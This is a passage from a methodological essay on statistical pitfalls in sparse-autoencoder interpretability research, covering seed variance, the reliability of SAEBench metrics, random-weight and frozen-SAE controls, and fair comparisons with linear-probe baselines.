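The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom, and it is larger when there are fewer runs to estimate $s$ from. With three runs of each method, $t$ is 2.78. If $s$ is 0.02, the gap between the methods must be at least $2.78 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.045. The team's gain of 0.02 is less than half of that. Two runs each would raise the threshold to 0.086, while five would lower it to 0.029 and ten to 0.019. With only one run of each method, the team can't estimate $s$.

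The threshold applies to the gap the team observes. If the true gap were 0.045, only about half of such experiments would observe a gap above the threshold. The true gap would have to be about 0.06 for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of doing so. So a gap below the threshold doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

### Many clauses, one SAE

The team may answer that it tested both SAEs on 100,000 clauses. If it trains $S$ SAEs with one method and tests each on its own $n$ clauses, the variance of the average accuracy is

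$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{S\,n}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread between retrained SAEs and $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is the spread between single clauses, about 0.29 for a latent that is right 91 percent of the time. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 0.02, the score of one SAE tested on 1,000 clauses has a standard deviation of 0.022. Testing that SAE on 100,000 clauses only lowers the standard deviation to 0.020, while averaging the scores of three SAEs tested on 1,000 clauses each lowers it to 0.013.

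Extra clauses measure one SAE more precisely, but a claim about a training method covers all the SAEs the method would produce, and the team has a sample of one. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a set of retrained copies of the language model BERT, makes the same point about comparing training procedures. It recommends a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) that accounts for both the training seeds and the finite test set. If the team claims only that one released SAE beats another, $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ doesn't matter and the 100,000 clauses are the right evidence.

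### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Papers that introduce new SAE training methods usually support them with results from SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's evaluations and advises against using two of them because they did so badly.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether an SAE keeps related classes apart. In one version, SAEBench takes biographies of people in four professions and trains a probe for each profession on the SAE's latents. For each profession, it then finds the $N$ latents whose removal most damages that profession's probe and sets them to zero. The profession's score is its probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the other three probes, and TPP is the average of the four scores. If the nurse probe loses 6 points and the others lose an average of 1, the score for nurses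 is 0.05.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on skewed data, for instance biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. The probe can then succeed by detecting gender. SAEBench sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

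$A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on data without the skew. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 and the fair probe reaches 0.90, the score is 0.25.

In the audit's simplest test, Chanin evaluated one public SAE five times with different seeds. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column below shows how far apart the scores from two single evaluations must be for the difference to be significant at the 95 percent level.

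| Evaluation | Mean | Standard deviation | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

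TPP at its usual setting of N = 10 is even noisier relative to its score. It averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.039, more than the average score itself, for the difference to exceed the noise. Sparse probing and sae-probes both fit a probe to a handful of latents, but sae-probes is much steadier, probably because it uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and chooses the strength of its penalty by cross-validation.

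These thresholds leave out retraining, because the SAE never changed. (For averages over several runs, Chanin gives the same formula as above, but the rounded multipliers printed beside it, 1.6$s$ for three runs and 1.0$s$ for five, are too small. The formula gives 2.3$s$ and 1.5$s$.)

To include the noise from retraining, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a type that learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The versions differed in one setting, and Chanin trained each with three seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, the choice of version explained 5 percent of the variance in scores and the seed explained 71 percent. Only 7 of 34 scores showed a reliable difference between versions, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. For nine scores, a different version scored best with each seed, but Chanin calculates that this would happen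 38 percent of the time if the winners were picked at random.

In a separate set of four SAEs from two architectures, TPP fell as training went on for all four when N was 50 or more, and SCR fell for two of them even at N = 10. TPP at N = 500 is fairly repeatable, and different seeds mostly agree on how it ranks the Matryoshka versions, so a team could report tight error bars on it and still give undertrained SAEs higher scores.

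The remaining test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could compare each score with an SAE's true quality, measured by how closely its directions matched those of the known features. Across 35 trained SAEs, TPP at N = 10 had a rank correlation of −0.03 with true quality. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500. Even at N = 10, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained SAEs.

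The case against SCR at N = 10 is weaker than the case against SCR at large N. At N = 10, its correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data, but each variant had only five trained SAEs and one seed, too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

### Automated interpretation with other passages and prompts

Automated interpretation has more components that can vary, since one language model writes a description and a judge scores it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four of them on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It used four text collections, five random draws of the passages used to describe a latent, two models to write the descriptions, and three paraphrases of each description.

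They also compared four scoring methods. In *simulation*, the judge predicts how active the latent will be, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and its real activity. In *detection*, the judge separates passages that activate the latent from random ones. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether highlighted words fit the description. In *purity*, it rates how clearly passages express the described concept, and the score is high if the latent is most active on the clear cases.

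The table gives Pythia's intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value near 1 means latents keep their scores when the procedure changes. A value at or below zero means no detectable consistency.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
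| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A latent's score can reasonably vary somewhat with the text collection, because a latent for program code should look different on Wikipedia, but it should not vary with which passages are drawn. For one latent, five draws led to almost identical descriptions, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The type of SAE accounted for only 2 percent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, compared with 50 percent for the draw and 38 percent for the text collection. The largest share for SAE type in any setting was 15 percent, for detection on Apertus.

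These shares describe scores for single latents, and averaging over many latents removes much of the noise. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench judges each latent on only 14 passages, so one changed verdict moves that latent's score by about 7 percentage points. The same change hardly moves an average over 1,000 latents, which is why Chanin measured a standard deviation of only 0.004.

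But averaging helps only if the errors are independent. In van der Ben and colleagues' work, the *average* simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With about 240 latents, independent errors would shift the average by only about 0.02. Most of the scores must have moved together, and they suspect the passages held out for scoring were the cause. Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

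The problem is bigger for teams that pick out the "most interpretable" latents. For every scoring method except fuzzing, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Gemini Flash was the only judge, and a different judge might give different results.

### Circuits found on resampled data

A *circuit* is a small set of connections inside a model that researchers believe produces a particular behavior. To find one, they replace the signal on a connection with its value on an altered input, measure the effect on the output, average over many examples and keep the connections with the largest average effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the resulting circuit depends on the examples and settings.

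When the effects were computed exactly on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often about half its mean. With a faster, commonly used approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The examples were then resampled 100 times, and the circuit search was repeated each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either). At that value, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

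Newly generated data sets gave a higher average (0.79) than resampling did (0.56). Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37 percent of the examples and repeats others, so 0.56 may exaggerate the instability a team would see with fresh data.

Settings could matter more than data. On a "greater than" task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave one of 28, with only 3 in common. Both reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates near 20 percent. Such a result can show that a set of connections is enough for a certain level of performance, but calling that set *the* circuit requires more evidence. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings before calling a circuit stable.

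### Error bars, pairing and cost

Authors often respond to this objection by adding an error bar such as "± 0.02" to a table. Readers need to know what varied and whether 0.02 is a standard deviation or a standard error, and conference checklists include both questions. A claim about a training method needs error bars computed across training runs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains each configuration 13 times and counts each run as one data point. It compares configurations with a permutation test, which shuffles the configuration labels among the runs and counts how often a gap at least as large appears by chance.

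That test can't reach the 95 percent level with three runs per method. Six runs split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. The threshold of 0.045 relies on the added assumption that scores follow a bell curve. But the share of variance that these SAEs reconstructed differed by only about 0.001 between seeds, so even a small gain in reconstruction could be convincing after a few runs.

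Reporting only the best seed is worse than omitting error bars, unless the claim is that a good solution exists. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) shows its best seeds on artificial data because it makes that kind of claim, and it gives averages over ten seeds in an appendix. If two methods are identical and $s$ is 0.02, the best of ten runs of one would beat a single run of the other by about 0.03 on average.

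Scores are also noisier when test examples are similar. Clauses from the same contract resemble one another, so 1,000 clauses from 20 contracts carry less information than 1,000 from separate contracts. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, reports that accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error.

A paired comparison, which looks at both SAEs' answers on each example, can detect smaller differences than a comparison of their overall accuracies. Suppose both of the team's SAEs classify the same 1,000 clauses. The new one alone is right on 40 of them, the old one alone is right on 20, and they agree on the rest. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives the 0.02 gap a standard error of 0.012, so the gap isn't significant. Comparing them clause by clause reduces the standard error to 0.008, which makes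 the gap significant, though the result still applies only to these two SAEs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with explaining this advantage of pairing for language models.

A team can also pair training runs by giving both methods the same seeds and subtracting the scores seed by seed. With only three pairs, this helps only if the correlation between the two methods' scores is above roughly 0.6, because the test has two degrees of freedom instead of four. If sharing a seed doesn't make the scores more alike, the required gap rises from 0.045 to 0.070.

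Scoring both methods with the same text collection, passages, prompt and judge removes a different source of error, but it requires rescoring the older method instead of copying a number from its paper. Van der Ben and colleagues ask authors to name the text collection and the model that wrote the descriptions, to state how they selected passages and how many draws they made, and to report at least one measure of stability. Even with identical settings, the winner might change on another text collection, so a small gap is worth checking on a second one.

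On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, Chanin's Gemma SAEs took about 3 hours each to train on 300 million tokens and about 12 hours on 1.5 billion. Training two methods three times each would take 18 hours at the shorter length, which is feasible during a rebuttal, and 72 at the longer. Chanin thought repeating the longer runs with more seeds would take too much compute. Training all 16 Gemma SAEs took about 84 hours, but evaluating their saved checkpoints took 500 to 650. A team that needs only final scores could skip most of those evaluations and use the time to train more seeds.

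If the team can't repeat full-length runs, it can estimate $s$ from shorter ones. If five short runs give $s = 0.02$, the scores of two single full-length SAEs would need to differ by about 0.08. This assumes that scores vary between seeds as much in long runs as in short ones, which the team can't check without repeating a long run. With a gain of 0.02, the team would have to limit its claim to the two SAEs it trained.

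## Missing random controls

Repeating an experiment shows how much a score varies between runs, but it doesn't show whether every run gets that score for the wrong reason. The invented team might train ten SAEs, find a latent in each that classifies about 91 percent of clauses correctly, and report a tiny error bar. If it then replaced the language model's weights with random numbers, trained an SAE on the randomized model, and found a latent that scored 89 percent, almost none of the 91 percent would depend on what the original model learned. The latents would probably be detecting the word "shall", because a model with random weights still passes the identity of each word from layer to layer.

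Reviewers ask for a random control to check whether a method also finds structure where a model has learned none. The researchers randomize one part of the procedure, keep the rest the same, and measure how much the score drops.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who used probes met this problem before SAEs were common. A probe has its own weights, and with enough of them it can learn a task that the language model hasn't. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed also training the probe on a second task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on), the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "lease" might always be tag 12. No language model has learned these tags, so the probe can do well only by memorizing which word goes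 with which tag.

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes are trained on the same activations. A linear probe gets 95 percent on the real task and 60 percent on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 35 points. A larger probe gets 96 and 90 percent, for a selectivity of 6 points. The larger probe is more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model because the probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective.

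The legal team couldn't copy this control directly. It works for tagging because the same words appear in the training and test texts. If the team gave each of its 1,000 clauses a random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen clauses. Control accuracy would be about 50 percent for every probe, so selectivity would give no information beyond accuracy. The team would have to randomize something that recurs, for instance by giving each main verb a random label, so that every clause whose main verb is "deliver" gets the same label.

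Selectivity also depends on the probe, so a weaker probe can have higher selectivity on the same language model. Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that a probe meant to estimate how much information the activations contain should be as accurate as possible, because a deliberately weak one gives an underestimate. A control task also changes only the labels, so it can't show whether a probe would do just as well on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several studies in which probes accurately recovered information from randomized embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

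### What to randomize

An SAE study has more parts that researchers can make random. Each choice tests a different innocent explanation for a good score.

| Made random | Kept | Explanation ruled out if the real score is clearly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Trained model and SAE | The search found a good latent by luck |
| All model weights | Text, architecture, SAE training | Word identity and the architecture are enough |
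| Model weights except embeddings | The above, plus trained embeddings | The trained embeddings are enough |
| Decoder directions | Trained model, trained encoder | Any directions will do once the encoder has adapted |
| Encoder directions | Trained model, trained decoder | Any detectors will do if there are enough of them |

Shuffling the labels takes the least work of these controls and is the easiest to beat. With shuffled labels, the best of the team's 16,384 latents would get about 57 percent of the clauses right by chance, so chance doesn't explain the 91 percent. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the word "shall", so it can't show whether the latent only detects that word, whereas randomizing the model's weights can.

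Some controls are uninformative for some methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, among other controls, randomly rotating the activations. This is a sensible test of claims about single neurons, but not of linear probing results, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

### The dead-salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases, but it doesn't help when a probe beats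 chance for a real but uninteresting reason, such as the word "awful" still being detectable after passing through random layers.

For those cases the paper proposes a hypothesis test:

1. Run the method on the trained model and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Make $B$ copies of the model with random weights, run the whole method on each, and record the $B$ scores.
3. Count how many random copies do at least as well as the trained model, and compute
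$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\,\}}{B + 1}$$

Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value controls the false-positive rate for any number of random copies $B$. It also makes the smallest possible p-value $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 with 20 copies and about 0.01 with 100.

The test changed the results of three probing experiments, each with 100 random copies. In the first, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although later layers were starting to score higher. In the second, probes identified parts of speech. All layers had looked informative against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag, but only the middle layers outperformed the random copies.

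The third experiment revisited a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the model's layers add spatial information, but much of what a probe finds was already in the embeddings.

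BERT may still represent sentiment. With 1,000 sentences and 768 dimensions, the probe had barely more examples than weights, which may have hidden a real advantage. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives the random layers. Given this test, the result worth reporting is how much better the trained model does than a random one.

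### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and prepared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- a model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
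- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never looks the same twice

They expected descriptions of latents to score at chance on the last version, which serves as a check on the scoring. They trained TopK SAEs on each version with 100 million tokens, 64 latents per dimension and 32 latents active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents drawn from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing (deciding whether highlighted words fit the description).

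On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the version fed with noise stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar across the trained and randomized models. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, where the randomized versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues repeated their measurements with five seeds on Pythia-70M, so the overlap on Pythia-6.9B is less well replicated, and a sample of 100 latents could miss a small difference.

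The pattern held with longer training on two of the models and across a range of dictionary sizes on another. Heap and colleagues also trained a deliberately poor SAE on Pythia-1B, with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less well than ordinary SAEs did, but its descriptions scored about the same, so the average description score on that model barely depended on SAE quality either.

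An SAE can find sparse structure in a random network's activations because the network preserves structure already in its input. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same few entries of $z$ active. Language is sparse in this way, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. In small artificial experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results on Pythia.

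They did find a difference that the average scores had hidden. For each latent, they took the passages on which it was most active and calculated $p_t$, the share of its total activity that fell on token $t$. The entropy of these shares measures how widely the activity is spread:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomized models and didn't rise in the same way, so their latents stayed active on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

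The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which suggests that SAEs will find meaning in anything. The new title attributes the problem to the metrics. The text now states that the paper does not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and it recommends treating the usual scores as "useful but insufficient" and routinely running randomized baselines. Papers that cite the old title as proof that SAEs find spurious features therefore rely on a stronger claim than the revised paper makes.

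### The single-token reply

Soon after the first version appeared, a commenter defended SAEs in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, arguing that the random models scored well because their SAEs still had latents for single tokens. These latents are the easiest to describe. For example, "Active on the word *tasks*" is a complete description that a language model can apply without error. The commenter noted that all three latents sampled from random models in the paper's appendix were of this kind.

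The retitled version shows nine latents from the randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B, each active on a single token in the passages printed. Some of the automatic descriptions are much broader. One latent is active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but is described as representing people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only the description could easily think the latent represents an abstract concept.

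Single-token latents can raise a random model's average description score above a trained model's, even if the random model has no good abstract latents. In a hypothetical example, 40 percent of the trained model's latents are single-token latents whose descriptions score 0.95, and the rest are more abstract and score 0.80, so the average is 0.86. In the random model, 90 percent are single-token latents scoring 0.95 and the rest are meaningless ones scoring 0.55, so the average is 0.91.

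Bricken and colleagues had already run this control in 2023, training an SAE on a randomized version of their one-layer model. In their account, quoted in the forum thread, they found many single-token latents, such as ones for "span", "file" and "nature". The remaining latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores in that study also differed between the random and trained models, which fits their own finding that the gap is wider in small models.

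Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. The researchers in that study could compare latents with the actual position of the pieces. Heap and colleagues point out that chess is very different from language, where the raw input already has sparse parts that match concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer stable latents in GPT-2 when its weights were random, which fits the same pattern.

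The single-token reply is therefore a good defence of SAEs, but not of average description scores. If a paper's evidence is that its latents average 0.90, explaining why random models also score highly only confirms that the average can't support the claim. The paper needs to report the single-token latents separately, or compare trained and random latents with similar entropy.

### SAEs with random parts

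An SAE trained on a randomized language model can still learn whatever structure remains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn.

The first test used artificial activations, so the true features were known. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity setting. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. But in that case BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 percent.

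Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. In this data set, the most common 9 percent of features account for roughly 59 percent of all feature activity, so recovering only those is a better result than "9 percent" suggests. When every feature was made equally common to remove this effect, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, but BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67 percent of the variance. For three of the four designs, good reconstruction is very weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

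The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A *soft-frozen decoder* can move each direction only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

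According to the abstract, these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline achieves all three scores. The table gives averages over three seeds, where available, for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with random directions drawn uniformly.

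| What the SAE can learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.80 of its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Encoder only (frozen decoder) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Decoder and thresholds only (frozen encoder) | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

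(The abstract's 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder whose random directions follow the overall shape of the activations.)

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point. The best of 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly argue that a soft-frozen decoder is extremely unlikely to contain a vector closely aligned with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, which supports their view that the metric is easy to score well on. Freezing the decoder completely lowered the score to 0.56.

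That 0.56 is close to the score for an edit that has no effect. The causal editing test replaces latent values for one city with those from another, so that the model could, for example, place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect gets 0 on the first part and full marks on the second, for an average of about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. In those two settings, working and broken SAEs get nearly the same score, so matching scores are weak evidence that two SAEs work equally well.

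Freezing the decoder is also the wrong control for the other two metrics. Descriptions and sparse probes depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control, and it makes a large difference to automated interpretation. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7, while the average score for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. The sparse probing score fell less, from 0.72 to 0.64, which suggests that a large collection of random detectors contains some useful ones by chance.

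The appendix qualifies the claim that frozen SAEs "match" fully trained ones. With three seeds per method, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The paper reports no significant gap in roughly a quarter of the sparse-probing and editing comparisons, but these counts give 19 of 60, or nearly a third. A comparison with only three seeds can easily miss a real difference, and the noise Chanin measured in SAE benchmarks is another reason to expect near-ties even when the SAEs differ.

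Korznikov and colleagues narrowed their claims much as Heap and colleagues did. The earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* said that SAEs recover only 9 percent of true features and "fail at their core task", and concluded that SAEs in their current state don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract on ICML's website limits the failure to three of four designs and concludes that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The experiments support the second conclusion much better. A tie between a trained and a random SAE may mean that training achieved nothing, or that the test is too blunt to detect what training achieved. For causal editing on layer 19, the narrow range of scores suggests that the test is too blunt.

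### Choosing a control that answers the objection

The legal team's claim concerns one latent, so average scores over random SAEs aren't enough to test it. The team should randomize the model's weights after the embeddings, train an SAE on layer 12 of that model, and repeat the search for the best latent. If the best latent in the randomized model gets 60 percent of clauses right, the trained layers clearly contribute to the 91 percent. If it gets 89 percent, the team needs harder clauses before it can say anything about obligation. For example, a latent for "shall" would misclassify both "The tenant shall be entitled to park", which grants a right, and "the tenant is required to pay", which imposes a duty without using the word.

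The compute needed for random controls depends on the method. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several random controls need at most one pass through the model, and that 20 random copies are enough to reach the 5 percent level. For an SAE, the method includes training, so 20 random copies require 20 more SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so a single test would take about 240 hours. Three random copies would take about 36 hours. They can't produce a p-value below 0.25 in the dead-salmon test, but they would be enough to reveal a latent that works almost as well without any learning.

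Claims based on ablations need a different control, because a language model with random weights has no useful behaviour to damage. Heap and colleagues make the same point about measuring how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions, because a randomized model's predictions are very poor from the start. A team browsing latents only for ideas needs no control until it turns one into a claim, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work.

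Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone using standard metrics to argue that a new SAE learns meaningful features also train all three frozen versions on the same data and score them on the same metrics. They also recommend using several seeds where possible and reporting the gap for each metric separately. Reporting the gaps separately matters most. If an SAE beats its frozen versions by 0.28 or more on explained variance but by only 0.03 on sparse probing, the comparison shows that training improves reconstruction but provides very little evidence about whether the SAE's latents match concepts.

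## Missing comparisons with simpler methods

A random control can show that the team's SAE learned something, but not that the team needed an SAE. Even if latent 7,041, at 91 percent, easily beats the randomized model, a linear probe on the same layer might score 95 percent, and a program that only counts words might score 90. The probe's score would undercut the claim that SAEs are a good way to detect obligations, while the word counter's would suggest that the team can't use these test clauses to distinguish detecting obligation from detecting vocabulary.

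### What has to be equal

A comparison with a simpler method is informative only if the authors give that method a fair chance.

| What to match | How the comparison goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | One method uses labels to choose its direction, and the other relies on an automatic description | Give both the same labelled examples, or give neither any |
| Input | One method sees every token and the other only the last | Use the same tokens, and let each method combine them in a way that suits it |
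| Tuning effort | The authors try many SAEs and latents but run the baseline once, with default settings | Choose the settings of both on the same validation data |
| Number of directions | One latent competes with a probe that weighs thousands of numbers, or 100 latents compete with one direction | Report results for several sizes |
| Intervention strength | The authors push harder along one direction than along the other | Tune each strength on separate prompts, then compare the best results |
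| Compute | The authors ignore the cost of training an SAE because they downloaded it | Report the cost of training and the cost of each use separately |

Which method performs better can also depend on the amount of labelled data. The team only needs its labelled clauses to choose one of 16,384 latents, but training a probe on them means fitting thousands of weights. Being restricted to one latent might help the SAE when there are 50 clauses, but it probably hurts when there are 50,000.

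*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a protocol that covers most of the table. It fits logistic regressions to 1, 20 or 100 latents and compares them with a probe on the full activation and with randomly chosen active latents, all averaged over the same 64 tokens. It sets the penalty strength by five-fold cross-validation and selects the latents again within each fold. Selecting them once on all the training data would let the validation examples influence the choice and make an SAE probe look better in validation than it is.

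### SAE probes on 113 data sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of SAE probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text they took Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, each with ten settings to choose from. They included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

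They then asked what an SAE adds for someone who already has the other tools. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, choosing once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines plus SAE probes. This "quiver of arrows" approach, as they call it, prevents the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one that does best on the test set.

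With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected by validation score for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as candidates slightly lowered the average test score. An extra candidate makes it more likely that noise in the validation scores will lead to the wrong choice of method. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

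SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

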